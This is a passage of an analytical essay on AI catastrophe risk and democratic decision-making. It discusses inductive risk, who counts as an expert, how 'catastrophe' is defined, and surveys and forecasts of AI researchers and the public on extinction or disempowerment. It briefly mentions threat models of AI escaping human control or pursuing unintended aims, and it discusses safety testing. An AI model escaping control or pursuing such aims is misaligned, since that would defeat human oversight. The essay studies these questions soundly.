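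Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy at the White House, thought the statement was counterproductive. He argued that any concrete version would be unpleasant to sign, because a worldwide ban might need a global organisation with almost unchecked power. He also didn't see how existing research could continue while everyone waited for proof of safety. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, replied that people rightly called for a ban on child labour before they had defined "child" or "labour". This is a good defence of a one-sentence statement, but legislators who banned superintelligence would eventually have to define "safely", just as those who banned child labour had to choose an age.

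The word "safe" blurs the division between the two conditions. Mowshowitz, who signed the statement, doesn't believe anyone can prove that a superintelligence is safe. He thinks people can only reduce the risk to an acceptable level, as they do with most things. If "safe" means "acceptably risky", a scientist who certifies a system as safe has also decided how much risk the rest of us should accept.

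### How much evidence is enough

The American philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists can't avoid making value judgments. No amount of evidence makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner wanted much stronger evidence that a drug didn't contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles had no defects. Philosophers use the term "inductive risk" for the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a claim, together with the harm that would follow.

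Richard Jeffrey, another American philosopher, replied in 1956 that accepting hypotheses isn't a scientist's job. The same batch of vaccine might be safe enough for cattle but not for children, so a scientist who declared it safe would be making a decision for people whose purposes she didn't know. She should report how probable it is that the vaccine is contaminated, and let the farmer and the paediatrician decide. For AI, this would mean that testers report the probability of each kind of harm, without ever calling a model safe, and a legislature or regulator decides whether to allow its release.

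Rudner had anticipated this reply. A scientist who reports a probability of 0.1% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 0.1%, and she could be wrong about that too. In 2013 the German philosopher Gregor Betz proposed that scientists hedge. If the evidence doesn't support 0.1%, it may support "between 0.01% and 1%", and if even that is doubtful, scientists can say that they can't rule out a catastrophe. Once they have hedged a claim enough, nobody could reasonably doubt it, and they no longer have to weigh the consequences of error.

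Heather Douglas, a philosopher of science, found in 2000 that the problem starts long before anyone states a conclusion. She examined research on dioxin, a toxic industrial by-product, in which pathologists checked slides of rats' livers for tumours. Over the years, three groups of experts examined slides from the same study and reached different totals. Some slides were borderline, but pathologists still had to classify them. Counting doubtful cases as cancer made needless regulation more likely, while counting them as harmless made it more likely that dangerous exposure would continue.

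AI testers have to make the same kind of choice. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions about dangerous viruses, and some of its answers are half right. A strict marker might call 40 answers dangerous and a lenient one only 15. Betz could tell the testers to publish both totals, and they should. But they also have to choose which questions to ask, how hard to try to get dangerous answers from the model, and when to stop testing. A report with results for every combination of these choices would be too long to use.

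Douglas thinks that scientists' values may influence how much evidence they demand, but may never take the place of evidence. A tester who dreads a pandemic may reasonably want more tests before she calls a model harmless, but her dread is not evidence that the model is dangerous. This rule is workable and leaves room for the public. For example, a regulator could instruct testers to count every doubtful answer as dangerous, so that at least an accountable body would have chosen how cautious to be.

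### One probability and two decisions

Even a perfect estimate would not decide whether to release a model. Suppose that a release brings a benefit *B* if all goes well and a loss *L* if it causes a catastrophe, and that the chance of a catastrophe is *p*. If not releasing the model counts as zero, the release pays on average when

(1 − *p*)*B* − *pL* > 0

which is true whenever

*p* < *B*/(*B* + *L*)

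Two experts, Anna and Ben, agree about *p* but not about how bad a catastrophe would be. Anna thinks it would be 99 times as bad as the benefit is good, so *L* = 99*B* and her limit is 1%. Ben thinks it would be 9,999 times as bad, so his limit is 0.01%. The table shows the average gain or loss each would calculate for a release.

| Chance of a catastrophe | Anna (*L* = 99*B*) | Ben (*L* = 9,999*B*) |
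|---|---|---|
| 2% | −*B* | −199*B* |
| 0.1% | +0.9*B* | −9*B* |
| 0.001% | about +*B* | +0.9*B* |

If the chance is 0.1%, Anna would release the model and Ben would not. More testing won't resolve their disagreement unless it moves the estimate above 1% or below 0.01%. A government that asked only Anna for advice would get a confident recommendation without learning that it depended on her values.

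Disagreement about the facts can also make no difference to each person's decision. If one group of testers puts the chance at 0.02% and another at 0.5%, Anna would approve the release and Ben would refuse it, whichever estimate is right. Betz's hedging would work well here, since both of them could decide from a range of 0.02% to 0.5%. But if the evidence only supported a range of 0.001% to 10%, neither could. For a technology as new as advanced AI, a range that nobody could reasonably doubt might well be that wide.

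*L* isn't purely a matter of values either. Anna and Ben may disagree about how many people would die, which is a factual question, as well as how to weigh those deaths against the benefits. The formula also assumes that people should care only about the average result, which many cautious people reject. The exercise still shows that experts could supply a range for *p* and describe what a catastrophe would involve, and that a legislature could choose the limit. The legislature should probably choose it before seeing the estimate for any particular model, so that nobody can adjust the limit to get the answer they want.

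### Who may judge, and who frames the question

It remains unclear who should take part in estimating *p*. Harry Collins and Robert Evans, sociologists at Cardiff University, addressed this kind of problem in *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002). They thought their colleagues had shown that scientists don't have a monopoly on knowledge, but hadn't explained how far the right to contribute to a technical judgement should extend. Collins and Evans extended it to people with relevant experience, whether or not they had a degree.

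One of their main examples came from the sociologist Brian Wynne's research on sheep farmers in Cumbria, in north-west England. In 1986, rain deposited radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl disaster on their hills. Government scientists expected the soil to trap the caesium within weeks, as clay does, but in the peaty soil of the hills the grass kept taking it up. Some restrictions on the sale of sheep lasted until 2012. The farmers knew the land and how their sheep grazed, but the scientists largely ignored them. Collins and Evans thought the farmers should have been heard as experts, even without formal qualifications. In their view, a Londoner who had never seen a hill farm had no such claim but could still vote on what to do.

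They also think that people can learn to discuss a science competently without practising it. Collins had spent years among physicists who study gravitational waves. In a test published in 2006, nine researchers in the field compared his answers to technical questions with those of a physicist. Seven couldn't tell which was which, and the other two picked Collins as the physicist. This is encouraging for regulators and legislative staff, who will have to argue with people who train large AI models without ever training one themselves.

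Under their criterion, a teacher whose pupils confide in chatbots could count as an expert on emotional dependence. But, like Dewey's argument, the criterion is less useful for catastrophes that nobody has experienced. For human extinction, it would have to include people with related experience, such as testing how AI models behave, and people would disagree about which experience is related enough.

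Sheila Jasanoff, who studies science and politics at Harvard, and Wynne replied to Collins and Evans in 2003. Jasanoff argued that choosing which technical question to put to experts is already a political decision. The public therefore needs to help frame the question, or experts may answer the wrong question well. Wynne objected that Collins and Evans assumed public controversies are about technical claims. In the dispute over genetically modified crops, for example, many people wanted to know who would control the crops and for what purpose, while officials kept reassuring them about health risks.

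The framing of an AI test can change its conclusion. To find out whether a new model makes it easier to build a biological weapon, testers have to compare it with something, such as an internet search, last year's model or a rival's model that anyone can already download. The same results might show a large increase in danger compared with an internet search and none compared with the rival's model. A company that chose the rival's model would be assuming, without falsifying anything, that a danger is acceptable once somebody else has created it. None of these comparisons addresses whether anyone should be building such models.

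Collins and Evans can accept most of this. Once an accountable body has chosen the comparison, most people still have little to add about what the results mean. But Jasanoff and Wynne are right that the public must be involved before the results come in. Otherwise, people can say how much of a risk they'll accept but have no say in which risk is assessed.

### What counts as a catastrophe

People have to define "catastrophe" before they can estimate its probability. In *Democratising Risk* (2024), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp argue that leading researchers on existential risk have put their own values into the definition. Both worked in the field when they first circulated the paper in 2021, Cremer at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Kemp at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.

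They criticise what they call the techno-utopian approach. Its followers believe that advanced technology could fill the future with enormous numbers of very happy beings, perhaps no longer human, and that people today have an overwhelming duty to make sure this happens. Nick Bostrom's definition of existential risk accordingly includes the permanent loss of humanity's potential as well as its extinction. Under this definition, a billion years of sustainable and fair life on Earth without major technological progress would be an existential catastrophe, as would extinction in a nuclear war. A permanent ban on superintelligence might also be one, and most people who heard an expert warn of "existential risk" would not know that the term could include such a ban.

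The philosopher Toby Ord estimates a one-in-six chance of existential catastrophe within a century. Journalists have repeatedly reported this as the chance of extinction, although his definition of existential catastrophe is broader. A legislator who made the same mistake might support emergency measures for the wrong reason.

Values also affect the size of the loss, so Anna's limit could change without her learning anything new about AI. Suppose Anna set her limit of 1% by counting only the eight billion people now alive. If she also counted the 10<sup>16</sup> future people in Bostrom's estimate, and left the benefit unchanged, *L* would be 1.25 million times as large and her limit would fall to about one in 124 million. If she then counted the benefits to those people too, the limit could rise again, and she might even conclude that not building the system was the greater danger.

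Cremer and Kemp think that few people share the techno-utopian outlook. They cite a survey in which fewer than a quarter of philosophers were consequentialists, who judge actions by their results, and only some of those would accept the rest of the outlook. They acknowledge that an unpopular view may still be correct, and that nobody has properly surveyed the world's population. Their evidence is therefore stronger for the claim that the researchers are unusual than for any claim about what everyone else wants.

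Cremer and Kemp also blame these values for the field's policy advice. Ord, for example, considers AI the largest existential risk of the next hundred years, but in his book *The Precipice* he recommends research into making advanced AI safe rather than delaying or stopping its development. Cremer and Kemp complain that researchers rarely ask how to stop dangerous technologies. That complaint is much less accurate now, because the Future of Life Institute, which they list among the field's well-funded organisations, called for a six-month pause in 2023 and published the Statement on Superintelligence in 2025.

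Cremer and Kemp's remedy resembles Christiano's division of labour. They want researchers to study how catastrophes could happen, and how likely they are to kill everyone, separately from the ethics of extinction and of different kinds of society. They also want researchers to state their moral assumptions openly, and assemblies of ordinary citizens to examine proposals for reducing the risk, because those citizens would have to live with the consequences. Cremer and Kemp admit that risk analysis will always be partly subjective, but think that precise definitions and open assumptions can make it less so.

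Experts could go some way towards this by splitting their single number for everything they fear into separate estimates for human extinction, a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity, a permanent dictatorship and a lasting halt to technological progress. A legislature could then decide which of these it wanted to prevent, and what it would give up to do so. Members of the public might also want to add an outcome the experts had left out, such as a future in which everyone is alive and comfortable but has no say in how the world is run.

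## Whether AI experts agree about the risk

Splitting the work between experts and the public helps only if the experts' estimates are useful. The reply that experts have already considered the matter also holds only if they agree and their agreement is reliable. A legislator usually can't judge a technical argument about how an AI system might escape human control, but she can learn a lot about the people making the argument.

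### When agreement is good evidence

The American philosopher Alvin Goldman asked in 2001 how a layperson should choose between experts who contradict each other. She can judge how well each answers the other's objections, count how many other experts side with each, and check their qualifications, interests and past record. Goldman thought the past record was often her best guide, because laypeople can check some predictions they couldn't have made themselves. For example, someone who knows no astronomy can see whether an eclipse happens when an astronomer predicted it would.

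Elizabeth Anderson, another American philosopher, added in 2011 that trustworthy experts expose their work to criticism, share their data, and stop repeating claims that others have refuted. In 2013 the philosopher Boaz Miller asked when knowledge is the best explanation of a consensus. He wanted the experts to mean the same thing by their terms, to have several kinds of evidence, and to come from varied backgrounds, which makes a shared prejudice less likely to explain their agreement.

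Agreement also counts for much more when the experts reached it separately. Suppose a question has two possible answers that seem equally likely beforehand, and an expert who studies it is right 70% of the time. If ten experts study it independently and all say yes, the odds that they are right are

(0.7/0.3)<sup>10</sup> ≈ 4,800 to 1

which is a probability above 99.9%. If nine of them simply repeated what the first one said, the odds are 0.7/0.3, and the probability is still only 70%.

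An outsider seldom knows which of these happened. If she thinks there is a 10% chance that all ten relied on the same source, her confidence in their answer should fall to about 76%. The drop is so large because ten independent experts of this quality would all agree less than 3% of the time, whereas ten people who repeat one source always agree. Unanimity on a hard question is therefore a reason to check whether the experts relied on the same source.

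*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 models from 33 developers answered a question about human extinction taken from a survey of AI researchers. The median answer was 10%, and nine in ten answers lay between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than that of the researchers' answers. But developers train their models on much of the same text, which probably includes news stories about the surveys of researchers, so the models' answers may add very little to what those surveys had already found.

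### What researchers said when asked

Most of the human answers come from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. It ran its fourth survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian news site, the organisers wrote to 19,874 addresses belonging to people who had published in six leading conferences and journals. About 10% responded, and the organisers analysed 1,580 responses.

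The survey asked researchers how likely it was that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The mean answer was 18.3%, pulled up by some very high answers. The median was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier. Across three versions of the question, 51% of researchers gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) describe a survey in which researchers seemed less concerned about existential risk. In June and July 2024, their team at University College London (UCL) invited 99,516 people who had written AI papers to take part, and analysed 4,260 responses. They asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" rather than asking for a probability. Of the 3,718 people who wrote an answer, 11% named malicious use, 10% misuse, 9% misinformation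 and 7% jobs, while only 3% named existential risk.

The two results are compatible, as Portfolio also points out. Most homeowners asked to name their greatest worry about their house would probably mention the mortgage or the damp, but they would still buy fire insurance. The 3% also depends on how the team sorted the answers. Ananya Karanam, who did most of the sorting, concedes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the figure "doesn't tell the full story". A further 4% wrote about keeping AI aligned with human values or under control, 2% about very advanced AI, nearly 2% about safety in general, and 1% about people losing power over their lives. Together with existential risk, these groups add up to about 12%, slightly more than malicious use, if no answer was counted twice. Even so, most researchers named other concerns, often about what people might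 do with AI rather than what AI might do by itself.

O'Donovan and colleagues object to asking researchers for probabilities at all, because doing so treats them as if they had privileged access to the future. They also note that AI Impacts focuses on existential risk. Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts survey, complains in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings have led people to underestimate how robust the survey's methods are. The UCL team had interests of its own, since it began the project hoping to make AI research more democratic.

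Both surveys have a more serious weakness, a low response rate, and anyone who dismisses one for it has to dismiss the other as well. About 760 researchers gave extinction or disempowerment at least a 10% chance, which is 4% of the addresses AI Impacts wrote to. UCL reports a response rate of 7.6%, but that seems to include everybody who opened the survey and gave up. The team analysed answers from 4.3% of the people it invited. AI Impacts checked who had replied to its 2023 survey and found that most groups did so at similar rates. This is somewhat reassuring, but it can't show whether worried people within each group were more likely to answer.

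### What happened when experts compared answers

The Delphi study of 272 experts, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, gave its panel a chance to move toward agreement. The experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk in September 2025. In October and again in November, they saw charts of everyone's ratings and anonymous reasons for them, and could then revise their own ratings. Of these experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

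The organisers counted the experts as agreeing on who was vulnerable or responsible only if at least 90% of them were within one point of the median on a five-point scale and more than 60% chose the median itself. By this strict rule, the experts agreed that the main responsibility for most of the risks lies with the developers of general-purpose AI, and they agreed about many of the groups they considered most exposed. But after two rounds of feedback, they still differed sharply on how likely the worst outcomes were.

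Feedback of this kind can remove disagreements that come from misreading a question. It can also pull people towards the majority, so 214 final ratings represent fewer than 214 independent judgements. The organisers also pre-filled each person's earlier answers, which may have had the opposite effect by making it easy to leave them unchanged. The study is therefore better evidence of disagreement than of agreement, because a difference of opinion that remains after people have seen everyone else's reasons twice is probably real.

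The way the panel was recruited may also have affected its ratings. The organisers invited 826 people from their own database or on the recommendation of other participants, and 163 took part. Roughly 100 more volunteered through a public form or came through professional networks. The organisers admit that people who volunteer for a study of AI risk may worry about it more than other experts do. Members also rated only the risks they claimed to know about, and people who have studied a danger for years rarely consider it trivial.

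### Agreement on what, exactly

Few researchers dismiss the risk altogether. In the AI Impacts survey, at least three-quarters put the chance of extinction or disempowerment at 1% or more. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews asked 103 researchers whether AI that improves itself could plausibly become a major risk to humanity within five years. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 30% found this very plausible, 33% somewhat plausible, and 8% not plausible at all. The sample is small enough that these figures give only a rough impression, but they are consistent with the larger survey.

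AI experts disagree widely about the size of the risk. A quarter of the AI Impacts respondents put it at 1% or less, and another quarter put it at 25% or more. The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet found an even wider range among 50 Nordic researchers and experts. According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, three mathematics professors in Gothenburg put the chance of an AI disaster before 2050 at 60–80%. Others considered it low, and a third group thought nobody knew enough to give a number.

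The estimates differ partly because people were answering different questions. The table compares the two large surveys with estimates by three people who work or have worked at AI companies. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects those three people's estimates in a note.

| Who | Outcome | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey, median | Extinction, or disempowerment as severe and permanent | No date | 10% |
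| Delphi panel, average for dangerous AI capabilities | More than a million deaths, $100 billion lost, or comparable harm to society | To 2030 | 21.5% |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Extinction | Ten years | Over 10% |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Extinction | No date | About 50% |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | Extinction, if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown | Three years | 70% |

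The Delphi figure looks higher than the AI Impacts one, but the two measure different outcomes. Hurricane Katrina did more than $100 billion of damage in 2005, which is far short of extinction. Miller's condition about shared terms should prevent this confusion. Journalists add to it. A summary at the top of the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) puts the danger in "this decade", whereas Hubinger wrote of the next ten years.

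The number 10% also comes up often. In September 2026 Geoffrey Hinton called it "not an unreasonable estimate" of the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade. In the same interview he said, "Nobody knows how to estimate it" (quoted in International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*). For some people 10% may just be a round number that means "unlikely but alarming". If so, the experts who say 10% did not all arrive at it by measuring the same thing.

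Researchers mostly consider other problems more urgent. When AI Impacts asked about the next thirty years, 83% expressed substantial or extreme concern that AI would help spread false information, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly chosen goals. The 46% is still much higher than one would expect from the UCL figure of 3%.

Researchers come closest to agreement on some modest policies. In the AI Impacts survey, 72% wanted more research on AI safety, and two-thirds of the UCL respondents thought the people who create AI systems should be responsible for the systems' real-world effects. But the AI Impacts respondents split almost evenly on how quickly to develop AI. When asked which pace over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34% chose a faster one, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one.

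Opinion may have shifted since. According to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*, nearly 40% of respondents in the Cybernews poll wanted to slow down work on the most powerful models, another 16% wanted a temporary pause, and a quarter wanted to keep the current pace. The polls used different questions and samples, so the change could be smaller than it looks. Either way, experts don't agree on how fast to proceed, so there is no consensus on pace for the public to accept.

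### Four kinds of expert

Estimating the chance of an AI catastrophe takes several kinds of knowledge. Machine-learning researchers know something about how capable AI systems might become. Safety researchers study whether such systems might pursue aims that nobody intended, and social scientists study whether governments and companies are likely to react in time. Staff at frontier companies have seen models that outsiders haven't. Hardly anyone is an expert in all these areas, so nearly everyone who gives a single number is partly guessing about matters outside their own field.

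Surveys also have trouble reaching the staff with access to the newest models. AI Impacts thinks its survey probably underrepresents them because their employers publish fewer papers than they used to. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he wrote that "the people building AI" earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He knows far more of those people than a pollster does, but he didn't interview a random sample of them.

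Palisade Research, a non-profit, interviewed 22 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic on video, and at first released 12 of the interviews. Irving compared the danger to a coin toss, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more, which he called absurdly high. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports Palisade's warning that the sample isn't representative. Palisade found people through its contacts, those with something to say were more likely to agree to an interview, and safety teams were overrepresented.

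O'Donovan and colleagues at UCL draw on a finding by the sociologist Donald MacKenzie that people who work directly on a technology tend to be less certain about it than those one step removed. If this holds for AI, a minister who meets a company's executives will hear more confidence than its engineers feel. The team thinks its results fit the pattern, but the support is indirect because it surveyed researchers rather than executives.

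Even within one profession, a panel's overall view can depend on who is on it. In a survey by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, 63% of male AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years, compared with 36% of female experts. The overall figure was 56% because most respondents were men. With equal numbers of men and women, it would have been about 50%.

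### Experts and the American public

Pew Research Center surveyed 1,013 experts between August and October 2024, drawing them from the authors and speakers at 21 AI conferences. It also surveyed 5,410 American adults that August. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* reports that only 17% of the adults expected AI to have a positive effect on the country. Among the adults, 51% were more concerned than excited about the spread of AI in daily life, compared with 15% of the experts.

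The public may know less than the experts on some questions about AI, but that isn't necessarily why it is afraid. 62% of the experts expected AI to leave fewer jobs for truck drivers, compared with only 33% of the public, and the experts have probably followed self-driving vehicles more closely. But 76% of the experts also thought AI would benefit them personally, compared with 24% of the public, while 43% of the public expected it to harm them. Both groups could be right about themselves. A machine-learning engineer may well get richer from a technology that puts a cashier out of work, so the two can disagree about whether AI is good for the country without either misunderstanding it.

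Someone can be optimistic about AI in general without being confident that it is safe. For example, they can expect AI to do the country good and still see a 10% chance of a disaster. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Luye Bao, Mikhaila Calice and Dominique Brossard, in which 41% saw both high risks and high benefits, compared with 21% of the public.

Experts and the American public agree on some of what they want done about AI. In Pew's survey, 56% of the experts and about six in ten adults worried more that the government would regulate AI too little than that it would go too far. Majorities of both had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly. Stanford's AI Index for 2026, quoted in The Next Web's *Stanford's annual AI report finds a widening gap*, concludes that the two groups "disagree on nearly everything about AI's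 future", which is too strong as a summary of what they want done. The UCL team found that its researchers and the British public both picked disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime as the main harms. They differed more about the benefits. Tech Brew (2025) reports that 54% of the researchers saw more benefits than risks, 33% thought they were about equal, and 9% saw more risks. Among the British public, 28% saw more risks.

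The UCL team also asked researchers what part the public should play. *Visions, values, voices* (2025) reports that the researchers tend to hold a "deficit model" of the public, blaming people's mistrust on a lack of knowledge. They want the public involved "downstream, not upstream", meaning that people would discuss how to use an AI system after others had decided to build it. When naming their greatest worry about AI, only 0.1% of the researchers, or about four people, mentioned that the public had too little say.

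Many AI researchers would probably sympathise with the reply that experts have considered the matter. But their view of the public's role is an opinion about democracy, and training in computer science doesn't make it better than anyone else's. The same researchers think it is more important for society to debate AI's risks than its benefits, and it is hard to see how people could do that well if they only joined in at the later stages.

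### How good the forecasts have been

No one can check a forecast of extinction the way Goldman's layperson checks a prediction of an eclipse. The best substitute is to look at how accurate experts have been on questions whose answers are now known, or at least at whether their answers are consistent with one another.

AI Impacts has repeatedly asked AI researchers when there will be an even chance that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. The typical answer was 2061 in its 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. The expected wait fell from 45 years to 18 in eight years. Researchers are right to revise their forecasts when AI improves, but forecasters who repeatedly have to move a date in the same direction were too cautious at the start.

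In the same 2024 survey, researchers asked when every occupation could be automated gave 2098, 56 years later than the date given for machines doing every task better and more cheaply. This is strange, since machines that could do every task could presumably do every job. The organisers don't know why the gap is so large. People who answer two such similar questions so differently probably don't have a settled view on either, and there is little reason to think their answers about extinction are more consistent.

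The Forecasting Research Institute, an American organisation that studies prediction, compares experts with superforecasters, who have an unusually good record of predicting world events. In a tournament it held in 2022, the superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the AI experts gave it 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. The experts also put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at about 3%, and the superforecasters put it at about 0.4%. The institute found no clear link between people's accuracy on short-term questions and how much danger they expected this century, so the experts' better forecast on the Olympiad doesn't show that their extinction estimate is more accurate.

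Since 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has run a panel of computer scientists, economists and other specialists. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys that also cover the general public. Portfolio reports that the public expected less progress than the experts on 71% of the questions, and that the median expert expected far less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers the panel's survey of April and May 2026, which asked, among other things, how soon a period of rapid progress might come. In another 2026 report, the institute suggested, based on recent test results, that its median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

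The experts' record therefore gives a legislator a reason to prepare for more capable systems than experts predict. It doesn't show how dangerous those systems will be, because faster progress could bring a catastrophe closer but could also speed up the research that might prevent one.

The institute originally presented 23% as the probability that AI would follow a scenario of rapid progress by 2030, but it had asked panel members what share of the panel would later say that the scenario had come closest to the truth. It corrected the wording after a blogger, titotal, criticised it, according to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*. The mistake is embarrassing for specialists in forecasting, but they published enough detail for an outsider to find it and then fixed it, which is how Anderson thinks experts should behave.

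### Money and other interests

In Pew's survey, 60% of the experts at universities had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies. The UCL team found that researchers in companies were also more likely to think the public worried too much about AI. It is hard to tell whether a salary changes people's opinions or whether people who already like AI companies go to work for them. A legislator should be cautious about a panel drawn from companies, because it would lean the same way whatever the cause.

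The interests don't all push towards reassurance. Some critics suspect that warnings of extinction are advertising, since a product that might end the world must be very powerful. Coxon insisted that his warning was "not a marketing stunt". Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind was more candid in her interview with Palisade, and invited viewers to be suspicious because the company pays her. Safety researchers need people to take the danger seriously if they are to get grants, and academics who study bias or misinformation compete with them for money and attention. (The Delphi study had its funding from the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, which reviewed the design but did not influence the results, according to the researchers.)

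The advertising theory fits some of the evidence badly. If companies paid their staff to exaggerate, researchers in industry would presumably name extinction as a worry more often than those at universities, but Karanam found that about the same share did in both groups. Money is also a less plausible motive for a warning from someone who has just resigned than for one from a chief executive. Nanda said he would leave if he didn't think his work reduced the risk. He may well be sincere, but this also means that a safety team will contain few people who think the risk is negligible or that working for the company makes it worse.

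Conflicts of interest matter less when other people can check a claim, as a drug regulator can check a drug company's. But the company that profits from releasing an AI system often holds the only full set of test results.

### Two ways to read the disagreement

In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, the American commentator Richard Hanania writes that an outsider can usually trust a consensus, but that these numbers show "the field can't agree on anything". One could argue further that forecasts ranging from almost zero to near certainty contain hardly any information, and that governments should deal with harms people can already see. O'Donovan and colleagues similarly ask policymakers to work on risks of clear public concern instead of speculating about future ones.

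Others could take the same numbers as a reason for caution. If structural engineers put a planned bridge's chance of collapse at anywhere from 1% to 25%, their estimates would show that they didn't yet know how to build it safely, and no town would open it to traffic while they disagreed.

The sceptical reading is right that nobody should treat 10% as a measurement. But it takes more than disagreement to justify ignoring the warnings, since that requires a reason to think the danger is small. Suppose a legislator is 90% sure that the calm experts are right and the chance of a catastrophe is 0.1%, and she gives a 10% chance to the worried experts, who say 10%. Her own estimate should then be

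0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 10% ≈ 1.1%

which is eleven times what the calm experts told her. To get close to their figure, she would have to be almost certain that the worried ones were wrong, and nothing in the forecasting record justifies that much confidence in either group.

Some of the low estimates may also assume that governments will act. A comment published with Hanania's article makes this point, and Williams's 70% is explicitly a forecast for a world without regulation or a slowdown. A researcher may give a low estimate partly because she expects strict safety laws, so a politician would be wrong to cite it as proof that the laws are unnecessary.

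The cautious reading also has a weakness, because the same arithmetic applies to cranks. If the legislator gave a crank who is certain that the world will end next year a 1% chance of being right, he would raise her estimate by a full percentage point. Disagreement is a reason for caution only when the people who raise the alarm deserve some weight. Many of those who worry about AI do by Goldman's and Anderson's standards, because they have relevant qualifications, they publish arguments that others can attack, and some of them warn against the companies that pay them. They have no record on catastrophes, which is a reason to give them less weight than an astronomer, but neither do the experts who say there is nothing to fear.

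Caution could begin with more safety research, which 72% of researchers want. It doesn't require a pause, on which they are divided. A government could also make developers show their test results to outside researchers, who might then settle some of the disagreement.

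## Whether ordinary citizens can judge AI risk

If AI experts can't agree whether the chance of a catastrophe is 1% or 25%, ordinary citizens are unlikely to settle it, since most have never read a paper on AI safety. They may still be able to say how much risk they would accept in return for the benefits, but only if they understand the question.

### What people know

Critics of democracy have long pointed out how little voters know. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found in 2022 that 47% of American adults could name all three branches of their federal government. A year later the figure was 66%. Tens of millions of people probably didn't learn this in a year, so such surveys may not be very precise, but even by the higher figure, about a third of adults couldn't name all three branches.

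AI is harder for citizens to understand than the branches of government. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Calice, Bao and colleagues, 2020) reports a survey of 2,700 American adults from early 2020. The average respondent answered about four of nine factual questions about AI correctly. Fewer than 15% considered themselves mostly or very well informed about the science of AI, its uses or its effects on society.

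That was nearly three years before ChatGPT, and people have since learned from using it. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 2,519 adults by the same university, Wisconsin–Madison, in October 2025. About three-quarters knew that an AI system can be wrong even when it gives a definitive answer, and 53% had seen one give a wrong answer that sounded real. But 42% also agreed that systems like ChatGPT "can only do what humans tell them to do", which many safety researchers would dispute. A chatbot's mistakes can teach people that it makes things up, but not whether a far more capable system would stay under control.

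People who know little about a subject may also form an opinion only when a pollster asks for one, and then the wording of the question matters. *What Do People Really Think About AI?*, a newsletter article, compares two polls from 2025. Ipsos asked whether products and services that use AI have more benefits than drawbacks, and Americans split almost evenly. Pew found far more people concerned about AI than excited. For the article, 500 more adults answered one of the polls and were interviewed with the help of AI. The article concludes that they had different things in mind when they heard "AI". Someone who likes current AI products but fears future AI could sincerely tell Ipsos that the benefits are greater and tell Pew that they are more concerned than excited.

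Other shifts in poll answers can reflect consistent preferences. *The AI Safety Majority* (AI Policy Institute, 2026) describes a June 2026 survey in which an American polling organisation asked 1,007 likely voters to choose between pairs of policies. They preferred mandatory safety standards to a ban on more powerful systems by 66% to 21%, but 63% chose a temporary ban when the only alternative was no rules at all. A voter who likes standards best, a ban next and no rules least would give both answers. Some opinions also hardly change with the wording of the question. When YouGov tried three wordings of a question about a six-month pause in April 2023, support stayed between 58% and 61%.

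### What people say they want

The Future of Life Institute, which published the Statement on Superintelligence, surveyed 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025. According to its report *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), 64% thought that superhuman AI should not be developed until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. Only 5% supported the status quo, which the institute describes as fast, unregulated development.

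The 64% includes both people who would allow superhuman AI once somebody proved it safe and people who would never allow it, so they would disagree if that proof arrived. The 5% is also easy to misuse. When the Future of Life Institute announced the poll, its president, Max Tegmark, said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". But 31% of the respondents were in neither the 64% nor the 5%, and some of them may have had no opinion.

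Among the respondents, 73% also supported slow, heavily regulated development, and 64% supported an immediate pause until developers could show that advanced AI was safe, so at least 37% must have supported both. They may have wanted a pause first and slow development afterwards, or agreed with anything that sounded careful.

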